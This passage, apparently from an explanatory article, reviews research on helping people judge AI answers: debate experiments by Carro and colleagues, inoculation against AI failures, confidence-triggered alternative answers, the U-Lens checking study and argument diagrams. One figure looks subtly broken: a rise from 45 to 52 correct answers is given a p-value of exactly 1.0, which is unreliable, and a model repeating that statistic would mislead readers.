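In a further experiment, Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate about one detail changes people's minds about that detail alone or about the overall account too. For example, someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed might therefore think that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. After a debate about that policy, the researchers asked people about a different detail, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

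Accuracy on the related question rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit transfers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). The percentages are consistent with 45 and then 52 correct answers from 89 people, too small a sample to establish whether correcting one detail changed the wider account.

According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate has outperformed a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters lacked this advantage, debate has not consistently outperformed letting judges answer directly. The opposing case is useful only if the second AI has information that exposes the weakness of the first argument. If both models have the same false information, the reader may get two poor arguments.

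### Proposals

Other ideas are plausible but have less direct evidence. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes letting people experience weakened examples of AI failure so that they can resist real failures later. The idea comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. Earlier trials built resistance to persuasion, but resistance alone wouldn't make users' trust track reliability. Lessons would also need examples in which the AI sounds just as persuasive and is right.

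Ibrahim and colleagues describe systems that show alternative answers when the AI's confidence falls below some level. This might work better than using the user's trust to decide when to show them, because a model's internal confidence can distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well. People would see the alternatives mostly when the AI was likely to be wrong, but this would not help when the AI was confident and wrong.

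People rarely have time to check everything, so an interface could also help them choose what to check. In the evaluation of *U-Lens* (2026), 18 participants could make only a limited number of checks on a long AI answer before preparing it for someone else to use. The least certain claim isn't necessarily the best one to check. The teacher would learn more by checking the censuses than the physicians, even if she doubted both equally.

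An assistant could make this clear by listing the claims each conclusion depends on and revising the conclusion when one of those claims turns out to be false. If the teacher found that nobody held a census, the assistant would withdraw the figure of 200,000 but keep the weaker conclusion that the official count was too low. It would keep the figure for the time being if she found only that the inspectors weren't physicians.

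The argument diagram that Villavicencio and colleagues tested shows part of this structure, but a score beside an argument doesn't show how much of the answer would still hold without it. People who saw the diagram also checked less, which suggests a risk. A language model would probably have to list the dependencies, and it could get them wrong. If it wrongly listed the death records as support for the 200,000, the teacher might reject the censuses and still have what looked like a good reason to keep the number.
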